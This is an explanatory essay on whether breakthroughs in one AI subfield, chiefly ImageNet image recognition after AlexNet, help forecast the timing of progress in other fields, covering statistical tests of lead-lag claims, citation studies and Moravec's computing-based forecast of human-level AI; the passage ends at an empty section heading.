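# Whether progress in one AI subfield predicts the timing of progress in another

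## What it means for one AI field to predict another

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly image recognition contest. It won by about ten percentage points, and within two years nearly every entrant had switched to the same kind of network. Forecasters have since used this sudden improvement in machine vision as evidence that translation, driving or general reasoning might follow after some delay. In this kind of argument, vision is the source field, where progress has already happened, and translation or driving is the target field, where the forecaster wants to predict when progress will come.

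### The 2012 result

The task was to name the main object in a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, explains that entrants trained their programs on more than a million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, then ran them on new pictures whose labels the organisers kept hidden. A program could make five guesses per picture because each picture had only one label, and a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The top-5 error is the share of test pictures for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

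AlexNet is a convolutional neural network. A neural network computes an answer from its input using many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them over many labelled examples to reduce the error. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how well the patch at each position matches it. One filter might respond to vertical edges anywhere in the image. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, so edges can combine into textures and textures into parts of objects. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used five such layers followed by three ordinary ones, with 60 million parameters, and trained the network on graphics processors. Training set the filters' weights, whereas the winning teams of 2010 and 2011 had relied on image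 features designed by people and used a learning algorithm mainly for the last step, sorting those features into categories.

*Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) gives the best top-5 error as 25.8% in 2011, 15.3% in 2012, 11.2% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. Russakovsky and colleagues give 16.4% for AlexNet, because the 15.3% figure belongs to a variant trained with extra images. A trained human gets about 5% wrong on the same task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so the contest winners passed human accuracy in 2015. In 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification track.

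The 2012 result stands out because the older methods had improved so little. The winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, but the 2012 runner-up scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Extending the contest's short record would have given a forecast of about 23% for 2012. The source field's own history therefore gave no warning of the jump, which matters when the jump is used to forecast progress in another field.

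Within weeks, a newspaper article extended the inference to other fields. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), on the front page of the New York Times that November, reported gains from deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) in vision, speech recognition and the search for drug molecules. It then raised the possibility of machines that converse with people, drive cars and work in factories, but did not say when.

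Shakirov argued that because machines surpassed human accuracy on ImageNet less than three years after AlexNet's win, it was reasonable to expect a similar gap between an early neural chatbot, which Google researchers described in 2015, and human-level reasoning. That would have put human-level reasoning in 2018. In August 2018, Dafoe noted in *AI Governance*, a University of Oxford research agenda, that AI systems still could not answer what seem like simple common-sense questions.

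### Occurrence, order and date

Markoff's article and Shakirov's estimate differ in how much they commit to. It helps to separate three claims:

- An occurrence claim: the target field will reach a given milestone at some point.
- An order claim: the target field will reach its milestone before, or after, some other field reaches its own.
- A date claim: the target field will reach its milestone by a stated year, or within a stated lag of the source field.

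A claim about when a field will advance implies that it will advance, and dates for two fields imply the order in which they will advance. But a claim that a field will advance, or that one will advance before another, doesn't imply any dates, although people often argue as if it did.

AlexNet was decent evidence for occurrence claims. The network learned its own filters, so the same procedure might work on data other than photographs, and there was already some sign that it did. In October 2012, a team of Geoffrey Hinton's students won a contest, sponsored by the drug company Merck, to identify molecules likely to make effective drugs. Markoff reports that they entered at the last minute and built in no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. This was a good reason to expect deep learning to spread to other fields, but it didn't indicate when that would happen.

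A claim about the order in which AI capabilities will arrive can be useful without dates. Brundage (2015) argues in *Modeling Progress in AI* that a plausible order in which job tasks will become easy to automate would help the public and policymakers even if nobody could attach years to it. But such claims depend on uneven progress. Dafoe observes that if most important capabilities arrive in one burst, much of the work on sequences is wasted. He adds that AI progress has tended to be gradual, piecemeal and uneven, in which case some capabilities should arrive long before others.

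For date claims, Dafoe's conditions for a good indicator are a helpful starting point. Let $E$ be the event that matters and $Y$ the indicator. He wants $P(Y \mid E)$ close to 1, so that the indicator shows up when the event is near, and $P(\text{not } Y \mid \text{not } E)$ close to 1, so that it stays away otherwise. Take $E$ to be "the target field reaches its milestone within five years" and $Y$ to be "the source field has had a breakthrough", and suppose a forecaster starts out giving $E$ a 10% chance. If breakthroughs in the source field turn up in 90% of the cases where the target is close and in 30% of the cases where it isn't, seeing one should raise the estimate to

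$$P(E \mid Y) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 25\%.$$

If the target field has a 10% chance of advancing soon, and breakthroughs in the other field occur 90% of the time whether or not it does, then seeing a breakthrough leaves the estimate at 10%, however impressive it was. Most of the dispute is about the false-alarm rate, which is how often such breakthroughs occur when the target field does not follow. One famous success is not enough to estimate that rate, which takes a set of past cases, including those where the target field did not follow.

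### What could link the dates

The false-alarm rate can be low only if something links the two fields' timing. The three main candidates are a common cause, direct import and complements.

A common cause drives several fields at once. The first item on Dafoe's list of ways AI could advance quickly on a broad front is that many tasks may depend on one ability, so whoever achieves it gets all of them. His example is deep learning, which unlocked image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing. Cheaper computing is another common cause. According to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), a shortage of computing power limited even the first neural networks, and specialised hardware relaxed that limit only in the decade or so before the paper appeared. Hinton similarly told Markoff in 2012 that one only had to keep making the networks bigger and faster.

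Fields whose progress has a common cause should advance at around the same time, and either may go first. The events of 2012 fit this pattern rather well. Microsoft announced speech recognition software with 30% fewer errors in the same autumn as AlexNet's win, and a Swiss laboratory's program had already beaten human experts at identifying German traffic signs in 2011. AlexNet caused neither result. If a common cause is the main link between two fields, a forecaster would do better to watch that cause, such as the price of computing, than to wait for news from the source field.

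Direct import means reusing a method or model from the source field in the target field. Pretraining, in which researchers train a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task, became a common form of it. In direct import the source field comes first, and the lag is the time that adaptation takes. For example, in 2013 the organisers of the ImageNet contest added object detection, which requires a program to find every instance of every listed object in a picture. Most entrants that year used convolutional networks, but the detection winner built its system on older features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. A year later almost all teams used convolutional networks, and detection accuracy nearly doubled. The shift therefore took until the second contest after AlexNet's, even among researchers who shared a workshop with the AlexNet team.

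Complements are inputs that are worth little without each other. Dafoe writes the extreme case as a function, $f(X, Y, Z) = \min(X, Y, Z)$, in which progress equals the level of the lowest input. Suppose a technology needs accurate recognition ($X$), training data ($Y$) and reliability ($Z$), and that these stand at 4, 6 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, so performance is 2. If a breakthrough in the source field lifts recognition from 4 to 9, performance is $\min(9, 6, 2)$, which is still 2. Some years later, engineers raise reliability to 5, and performance rises to 5. When they raise reliability to 8, performance only reaches 6, because training data is now the lowest input.

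The length of the lag between recognition and performance depended entirely on reliability, so the history of recognition can't be used to predict it. An observer who saw only recognition and performance would record a lag of "some years" and might expect the same lag in the next case. The breakthrough did matter, because performance could never have risen above 4 without it. The observer could use it to predict something about whether progress would come and how much, but not when.

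Dafoe has two names for this situation. An unjammed bottleneck is the arrival of the scarce input, and an overhang is the stock of other inputs that had built up before it arrived. AlexNet fits both descriptions. The 2010 contest offered about 1.46 million images, while the leading earlier contest had fewer than 20,000, but no one made full use of them for two rounds. Convolutional networks were older still, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Hinton and fellow deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio recalling that most vision researchers had largely forsaken them until the 2012 contest.

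Real inputs are rarely such strict complements. The contest's localisation task, added in 2011, is a milder case. A program had to label an object correctly and draw a box around it that matched the true one closely enough. The task used the same photographs as the classification task. The errors below are from Shakirov, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Classification error (%) | Localisation error (%) | Difference (points) |
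|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8 | 42.5 | 16.7 |
| 2012 | 15.3 | 33.5 | 18.2 |
| 2013 | 11.2 | 29.9 | 18.7 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 18.6 |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 |

The difference is roughly the error that comes from placing the box, though the two tasks sometimes had different winners. Localisation error fell by almost one point for each point that classification error fell. Box placement did not improve between 2011 and 2014, and then its error fell by about 70% in a single year. Nothing in the classification column indicates that this would happen in 2015. Using the timing of a breakthrough in one field to predict the timing in another therefore needs a good argument, since timing can differ even between two tasks on the same photographs.

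Dafoe's last mechanism is a complementary cluster, in which several fields speed each other up. Better language understanding could make it cheap to build large datasets from the internet, those datasets could help systems transfer what they learn from one task to another, and that could improve language understanding further. Progress in one field of such a cluster would help predict when the others will advance, since each advance brings the next one closer. Dafoe offers this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is.

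When Brundage surveyed the subject in 2015, nobody had turned any of this into a working model. He found it "not obvious" how to relate progress in subfields to progress on general intelligence, and he wrote that the connections between subfields needed more work. He suggested drawing on research on human intelligence, where psychologists have modelled mental abilities that reinforce one another. A model of AI could give each pair of abilities a positive interaction, where combining them helps, or a negative one, where combining them reduces performance. He did not put numbers on the interactions, so the scheme can't estimate how long progress in one subfield would take to follow progress in another.

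### Which milestone

Any lag also depends on which two events the forecaster measures between. Four kinds of milestone turn up in these arguments.

- A benchmark result is a score on a fixed test, such as 3.6% on ImageNet. Scores are comparable from year to year until the best systems run out of room to improve.
- A demonstration is a performance under conditions that the developers choose. In October 2012 Richard Rashid, Microsoft's head of research, gave a lecture in Tianjin while software transcribed his English and then spoke it in Mandarin in a simulation of his voice. By his own account the speech recogniser still got about one word in seven or eight wrong.
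- A product is a system that customers can use. Markoff mentions Apple's Siri and Google's Street View, which used machine vision to identify addresses.
- Wide deployment means that a system does the work routinely for most of the people or firms that could use it.

The examples from 2012 suggest that these four stages have no fixed order or standard interval between them, since deep learning was already at work in Siri and Street View while the striking contest results were still coming in. A product can come early if its task is narrow and its users forgive mistakes. Wide deployment can come very late, and Brundage lists some reasons why. A system may beat people in almost every case but fail catastrophically in the rest, which would put off a company worried about lawsuits. It may need an expert to set it up for each new use. Jobs also involve several tasks, and having one system that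 sees well and another that handles language well doesn't mean that anyone can combine them in a single machine.

A forecast that starts from a benchmark in the source field and ends at deployment in the target field adds up two delays: the time until the target field gets its own benchmark result, and the time from that result to routine use. Only the first depends much on the source field. Measured by benchmark results, the lag from image recognition to drug discovery was about zero, since Hinton's students won an image recognition contest and the Merck drug discovery contest in the same autumn. The lag is much longer if the endpoint is a medicine that doctors prescribe, because a promising molecule still needs years of laboratory work and clinical trials.

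## How the claim can be tested

Researchers have at least four ways to test whether progress in one field helps predict when another will progress. They can collect past lags between fields, score old forecasts, run a regression on the two fields' results, or use citations to trace methods from one field to another. Scarce data limits all four, because AI has had few breakthroughs and most records of its progress cover only a few years.

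### Collecting past lags

A forecaster lists past breakthroughs in source fields, finds the comparable milestone in each target field and records the number of years between them. Those lags give a range for the next lag. It's best to work with their logarithms, because a few lags tend to be very long, and on a logarithmic scale half the usual lag and twice the usual lag are equally far from it.

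Suppose there are $n$ past lags. Let $m$ be the mean of their natural logarithms and $s$ the standard deviation. The prediction interval for the logarithm of the next lag is

$$m \pm t \times s \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

The value of $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom and is larger when there are few cases. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual lags, and the $1/n$ accounts for the uncertainty about their mean.

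Five invented lags of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years illustrate the calculation. Their logarithms are 0.69, 1.10, 1.39, 1.79 and 2.08, with a mean of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 0.55. For an 80% interval, $t$ is 1.53, so the logarithm of the next lag should fall within $1.53 \times 0.55 \times \sqrt{1.2} = 0.92$ of the mean. In years, the median is about 4.1 and the 80% interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.3. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 21.7.

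That is a wide range for five cases that look fairly regular. Even twenty lags with the same scatter would still give an 80% interval of about 1.9 to 8.6 years, because most of the width comes from real differences between the cases. With only one past lag, such as the time between progress in vision and progress in another field, the forecaster can't calculate $s$ and so can guess the middle of the range but not its width.

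The range should also move as time passes. If the target field still hasn't reached its milestone five years after the source field's breakthrough, the forecaster can rule out lags under five years, and the median for the whole lag rises from 4.1 to about 7.4 years.

The formula assumes that the lags are independent and comparable. Lags that all start from AlexNet share whatever was unusual about 2012, so five of them carry less information than five lags from different breakthroughs. The formula also can't include cases where the target field moved first, because a negative lag has no logarithm. Such cases may well occur when a common cause drives both fields, and if the forecaster drops them, the source field will seem to lead more often than it did.

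Leaving out the targets that have not arrived yet distorts the estimate more. Suppose a forecaster checks eight target fields nine years after a breakthrough that could lead to progress in each. Progress has come in five of them, after 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years. It will come in the other three after 12, 15 and 20 years, but nobody knows that yet. The five finished cases give the same median as before, 4.1 years, but all eight would give 6.7. Statisticians call the three unfinished cases censored because their lags are known only to be longer than nine years.

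The forecaster can use that partial knowledge. Let $f$ be the assumed curve for the lags and $F(x)$ the chance that a lag is shorter than $x$. A field that arrived after $L_i$ years contributes $f(L_i)$ to the likelihood, and a field that has gone $c_j$ years without arriving contributes $1 - F(c_j)$:

$$\prod_{i} f(L_i) \times \prod_{j} \left[1 - F(c_j)\right].$$

The log-normal curve that maximizes this product has a median of about 6.7 years. The exact match with the full data is luck. Even without a curve, the forecaster can rank the eight fields and see that the median lies between 6 and 8 years. The method can't distinguish a field where progress is slow from one where it will never come.

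Selection bias can also enter earlier, when researchers list the breakthroughs. People remember AlexNet partly because so much came after it, so a list drawn from memory will contain few breakthroughs that led nowhere. A fair list needs a selection rule that doesn't depend on what happened next. Sevilla, Ho and Heim propose something close to this in *AI Forecasting Research Ideas*, a set of suggestions by staff of the research organisation Epoch. A researcher would ask specialists and read old reviews to find out which methods were popular at each time in each domain of AI, list the paradigm shifts, and use Laplace's rule to estimate how often they occur. After $k$ shifts in $n$ years, the rule puts the chance of another one next year at $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

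The estimated yearly chance of a breakthrough depends heavily on where the count starts. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) counts three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the Transformer (a network design from 2017) and large language models. Laplace's rule then gives 4/16, or 25% a year. But those 14 years begin with a breakthrough. If nothing earlier qualifies, the same three over the 36 years of research that the paper covers give 4/38, or about 11% a year.

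The base rate of breakthroughs matters because some will follow others by chance. Suppose a target field has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in any year, with no link to the source field. The chance of at least one within five years is still $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. With five unrelated target fields like this, the chance that at least one has a breakthrough within five years is 93%. Someone who picks the target field afterwards will nearly always find a lag to record.

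Choosing the milestone after the fact causes a similar problem. In object detection, the lag from AlexNet is one year if the milestone is the 2013 contest, when most entrants used convolutional networks, and two years if it is the 2014 contest, when accuracy jumped. This choice changes the lag by a factor of two, which is more than the factor of 1.7 corresponding to the standard deviation of the five invented lags.

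### Scoring forecasts against a baseline

A forecaster who writes a prediction down in advance can't choose the breakthrough or the milestone later. The prediction needs a checkable milestone, a deadline and a probability. Markoff's 2012 article gives no deadline. Shakirov's estimate implied a year, but people could argue indefinitely about whether a given system has reached human-level reasoning. Expert surveys are a better source of predictions because they ask many people for dates or probabilities in the same form.

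The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 70% to something that happened scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For forecasts that name a year, the simplest measure is the number of years between the forecast and the event. If the milestone hasn't happened yet, the error is censored, meaning that only its minimum is known. Leaving those forecasts out would exclude the most over-optimistic ones from the score.

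The natural comparison for a cross-field forecast is a baseline forecast that uses only the target field's own history. If the cross-field forecast is no more accurate than the baseline, the source field has added nothing, however accurate the forecast looks.

The ImageNet errors that Shakirov compiled are enough for a small demonstration. Both forecasts predict the yearly fall in localisation error, which measures mistakes in naming an object and drawing a box around it. The baseline repeats the previous year's fall. The cross-field forecast uses the previous year's fall in classification error instead. All figures are in percentage points.

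| Year | Actual fall | Baseline forecast | Cross-field forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 2014 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2015 | 16.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The baseline misses by 6.0 points on average and the cross-field forecast by 6.4. Both miss the big improvement of 2015 by nearly 12 points. Three forecasts are too few to show which rule is better, and the comparison isn't a real test because anyone who sets it up today has already seen the results. It does show that a strong resemblance between two fields may help little in forecasting next year's number.

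Testing the claim can take many forecasts, even when the cross-field forecaster is right. Suppose each milestone in a set of independent questions has a 60% chance of being reached, and the cross-field forecaster gives 60% while the baseline gives 40%. After nine questions, the baseline will still have the better Brier score 27% of the time, and it takes about a hundred questions to bring that down to 2%. Nobody has a hundred independent breakthroughs to ask about. Forecasters can get more questions by using smaller milestones, such as scores on particular benchmarks, but then they are testing a more modest claim.

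A good score also doesn't show why the forecaster succeeded. Someone who cites progress in vision may have beaten the baseline by tracking computing prices instead. The method is slow too, since a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score.

### Lead-lag regression

Where both fields have a regular series of results, a regression can do the comparison with the baseline all at once. The economist Clive Granger proposed the standard version in 1969. Let $y_t$ be the target field's result in year $t$ and $x_t$ the source field's. The equation is

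$$y_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\, y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} c_j\, x_{t-j} + e_t,$$

where $a$, the $b_i$ and the $c_j$ are coefficients that the regression estimates and $e_t$ is whatever remains unexplained. The researcher first fits the equation with only the target field's past, which is a baseline forecast, and then adds the source field's past. The hypothesis under test is that every $c_j$ is zero. If $S_0$ is the sum of squared errors without the source field, $S_1$ the sum with it, and $T$ the number of usable observations, the test statistic is

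$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/q}{S_1/(T - p - q - 1)}.$$

A large $F$ means that the source field's past improved the fit more than chance usually would. People then say that $x$ "Granger-causes" $y$, an unfortunate phrase because the test only concerns prediction. If cheaper computing improved vision after one year and robotics after three, vision would pass the test for robotics even if no discovery in vision had helped anyone build a robot. Forecasters could still use vision as a signal for as long as both delays stayed the same.

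The more serious problem is that series which wander or rise often look related when they aren't. If two people each toss a coin once a day and keep a running total of heads minus tails, the totals are unrelated, but each will drift up or down for long stretches. Over any given period, the drifts will often match or mirror each other. The statistician Udny Yule demonstrated this in 1926 and called it "nonsense correlation".

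More data doesn't stop unrelated running totals from appearing correlated. With 2,000 independent pairs of observations, the correlation between unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.02. But the running totals are random walks, and the correlation between two unrelated random walks has a variance that approaches 0.241 as the series grows, a standard deviation of about 0.49. The spread stays this wide because a longer walk has longer swings, so it looks much like a short one when drawn at the same size.

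Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, checked whether using ranks instead of the values themselves would help. Spearman's rank correlation barely helps, since its standard deviation is still 0.47. At 2,000 steps, the usual 5% test treats any Spearman correlation beyond 0.044 as significant, so nearly every pair of unrelated series is wrongly counted as correlated. Xie and Zhu prove that the false positive rate approaches 100% as the series get longer. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) reports the same weakness in *distance correlation*, a measure that also picks up curved relationships.

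Unlike those walks, benchmark results usually tend to rise, which makes unrelated results even more likely to correlate. From 2011 to 2015, the accuracy of the ImageNet classification winner had a correlation of 0.97 with any quantity that rose by a fixed amount each year, such as a child's age.

The standard remedy is to use yearly changes instead of levels. Changes in a random walk are independent of one another, so ordinary tests work on them. More generally, *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that for two unrelated series that keep returning to a fixed average, the correlation is normally distributed around zero once the series are long. However, taking changes discards any long-run relationship between the levels. Econometricians have tests for such a relationship, called cointegration, in which two series wander but stay a steady distance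 apart. ImageNet's localisation and classification errors might have seemed cointegrated from 2012 to 2014, when the difference between them varied by no more than half a point, but that difference fell by 13 points in 2015.

Testing the claim this way needs far more data than a yearly contest can supply. ImageNet's classification contest produced eight winning results, from 2010 to 2017, and therefore seven yearly changes. Suppose another field had a matching series. If the equation included two past years of each field, only five changes would be usable to estimate five coefficients, so it would fit perfectly whatever the data were. With one past year of each, six changes would remain for three coefficients, and adding the source field would have to cut the baseline's squared error by at least 77% to be significant at the 5% level. With thirty usable years, the required cut would be about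 13%.

A test that uses only a one-year lag would also miss an effect that takes three years to appear. If the researcher tries every lag from one to five years and reports the best result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. Most of the movement in such a series may also come from one jump, like the one in 2012. The estimate then depends on what the target field did after that jump, so it is still evidence from a single success story.

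Benchmarks add a bias because people tend to build one when they think systems are about to make progress on the task, so the record starts shortly before the rise and omits the flat years. Two such records will both climb, whichever fields they come from. Recent benchmarks offer many more data points because developers test new models on them every few weeks. Some researchers fit time horizons or common factors to those scores instead of running a Granger test.

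### Tracing papers and citations

Unlike benchmarks, research papers provide many dated observations in every subfield. One can test for direct import by checking when the source field's methods appear in the target field's papers. Three studies have used papers to compare AI subfields or to track breakthroughs.

*The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how fast papers appear, using about 117,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 1993 to 2019. The researchers sorted the preprints into nine subfields by topic words and calculated the average time between one preprint and the next. A new AI preprint appeared about every 39 hours in 1994 and about every 16 minutes in 2019. Language processing had the highest rate in the 1990s, and computer vision overtook it in 2008–2013.

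That overtaking reflects how many people were writing about each subject, so it doesn't show which one progressed first. The subfields also overlap. One preprint can belong to several of them, and 65% of the collection counts as machine learning, so a surge in machine learning raises the counts for several subfields at once. Among authors with more than five preprints, about three quarters worked in two or three subfields. This suggests a route for direct import, since many researchers could carry a method across themselves.

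Tang and colleagues also found that the average wait for a first citation fell from about 1.5 years for preprints from 2000–2007 to about one year for those from 2008–2013, and to between 0.1 and 0.2 years for those from 2019. They gathered the preprints in February 2020, so the 2019 average leaves out papers that took longer to be cited. The fall between the first two periods is more reliable because those papers had at least six years to be cited.

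Citations between subfields come closer to the question of what moves from one to another. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, took 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and assigned them to five subfields according to the conference. For each pair they divided the actual number of citations by the number to expect if papers cited one another at random:

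$$R_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{E_{ij}}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{N_i}{N} \times \frac{N_j}{N} \times C.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the number of citations from subfield $i$ to subfield $j$, $C$ is the total number of citations, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, and $N$ is the number in all five. If vision had 30% of the papers and machine learning 20%, the expected share of citations from vision to machine learning would be 6%. An actual share of 6.6% would give a ratio of 1.1.

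Li and colleagues found the same ratio for vision citing machine learning over the whole period, and it was the only link between two different subfields above 1. Vision's ratio for citing itself was 5.3, and language processing's was 4.6. Both fields came to cite machine learning more over time, with vision's ratio rising from 0.8 to 1.3 and language processing's from 0.6 to 1.1. This appears to favour a common cause, with vision and language both drawing on general methods more than on each other.

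However, the sorting rule weakens that reading. AlexNet appeared at the conference now called NeurIPS, which the study classifies as machine learning, so a language paper that cites AlexNet would count as borrowing from machine learning rather than from vision. The list of the most-cited machine learning papers also includes Faster R-CNN, a system for detecting objects in images. In addition, the expected number depends on how many papers a subfield has but not on how many references they contain, so a subfield with long reference lists automatically gets high ratios.

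The same study contains a real example of censoring. Li and colleagues measured how many days papers took to collect 25 citations. The average fell from about 1,150 to about 700, but it included only papers that reached 25, a threshold close to the median. A paper from 2023 counted only if it got there within a year or two, while one from 2003 could take twenty years. However, most of the drop came between 2010 and 2019, and papers from those years had longer to qualify, so some of the acceleration is probably real.

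Lu and colleagues studied how breakthroughs spread through research and lose their effect, using 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated each noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. They counted an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years, and removed it after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new ideas rose after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined both times. In each period, the number of ideas in the count grew along an S-shaped curve and then fell below the curve's ceiling. The fall was slight in the AlexNet period and steep in the Transformer period.

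The study divided the timeline in advance, at 2012 and 2017, and fitted a separate curve to each period. Because this split assumes that breakthroughs took place in those years, the curves can't show that they did. Another measure, which needs no split, is how unequally papers use different keywords, on a scale from 0 to 1. It stayed level through 2012, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 within eight years. By this measure, AlexNet had no visible effect on computer science as a whole, despite its effect on the ImageNet contest.

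The study also can't measure a lag between progress in vision and later progress in language, because it groups both under AI. Lu and colleagues state that neither publication data nor reviewers' judgments reliably identify the research that will start the next cycle.

The three studies date papers, citations and words, which track research activity. Because activity can rise years before a working system exists or surge only afterward, none of the studies measures when a system became able to do something. Citation data could still measure one part of a lag, the time from a method's publication to its first use in the target field. Measuring the rest would require linking those data to dated benchmark results.

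*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has a dataset that comes nearer to that. It lists 173 notable models, mostly for language and vision, each with the best performance of its time. The paper uses the dataset to compare companies with universities and does not examine whether one subfield led the other. The dataset would be flawed for measuring lags anyway, because a model needed at least 1,000 citations and use in large projects to be listed, which again selects advances that later work built on.

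## From machine vision to forecasts of human-level AI

Human-level AI usually means a system that can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. There are no past results to support a baseline forecast of it, so several forecasters have used the record of machine vision instead. They estimate how much computing a machine needs to match some part of the visual system, scale that up to the whole brain, and work out when that much computing will be affordable.

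### Moravec's retina calculation

The best-known version of this argument is by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He measured speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In thirty years of computer vision research, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey shades, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected coarse three-dimensional awareness to need 1,000 MIPS and finding objects in clutter to need 10,000.

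To convert brain tissue into MIPS, he needed a part of the nervous system whose job programmers already understood. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

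$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}.$$

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should therefore take

$$1{,}000 \text{ MIPS} \times 100{,}000 = 100 \text{ million MIPS}.$$

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was 1/30 efficient at chess, so he counted the result as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and 1/10 or 1/100 might have seemed just as plausible.

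The scaling ratio is another weak point. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. In a later version of his argument, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, Moravec scales by weight and gets a ratio of 75,000, close to the ratio by volume.

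Moravec based the date on computer prices. He thought that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, which he took to mean a "brain" costing about $1,000. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that 100 million MIPS would reach home computers before 2030.

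His paper says that individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998. If a machine that fast cost about $1,000, the brain-equivalent machine should arrive in these years:

| Doubling time | Scaling by volume (100 million MIPS) | Scaling by neurons (1 million MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2009 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2014 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2020 |

Hardware improves so quickly that a hundredfold difference between estimates of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only 7 to 13 years. This is a strength of the method if hardware is the only thing missing.

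### What came true

The yearly doubling didn't last. According to the later version that the Foresight Institute quotes, a personal computer in 2008 matched about 0.1 gram of brain. That is 1/15,000 of a 1,500-gram brain, or about 6,700 MIPS. Ten yearly doublings from 500 MIPS would have given about 512,000 MIPS.

In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts of human-level AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He reports that in 2009 Moravec expected a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer in another 20 to 30 years, between 2029 and 2039. He also cites a 2015 estimate by the research group AI Impacts that, by Moravec's method, brain-equivalent computing already cost about $3 an hour. At that rate $1,000 would pay for two weeks of computing, so the $1,000 computer Moravec forecast had not yet arrived. But the rate was below the American minimum wage, so it met the forecast's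 underlying condition that the hardware should cost less than a person.

Moravec didn't predict when machine vision would reach human scores, as it did on ImageNet in 2015, but his estimate of the computing it would need was roughly right. He estimated 10,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) for finding objects in clutter. Shakirov calculated that processing 24 images a second would take about 30 billion arithmetic operations per second with AlexNet and about 83 billion with GoogLeNet, a more accurate network from 2014. Counting one operation as one instruction, these are 30,000 and 83,000 MIPS. The tasks aren't identical, but Moravec's estimate was within a factor of ten of both figures.

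By 2015, machines had matched human scores in one visual task, and computing equivalent to a brain was cheap by Moravec's measure, but human-level AI did not follow. A defender of the hardware argument could reply that Moravec's estimate for the brain was too low. His 100 million MIPS is $10^{14}$ operations per second, and later estimates run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. At the top of that range, the cost rises from $3 an hour to $3,000. The hardware argument is hard to refute because anyone can explain a missed date by raising the estimate for the brain.

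A deeper problem with the inference from one faculty to all the others is that it leaves out the time it takes to find a method. The retina was a convenient starting point because programmers already knew how to detect edges, so the calculation estimates only the computing power needed to run a known method. The answer also depends heavily on the chosen faculty. Moravec notes that people do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS. If he had used arithmetic to rate the brain, the first electronic computers would already have surpassed it.

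In his paper, he forecast the hardware before 2030 but expected some abilities to arrive later. He compared computing to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess, with locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest ground. He expected the flood to cover those peaks in about another half century, or by the late 2040s.

### Adding up the cortex

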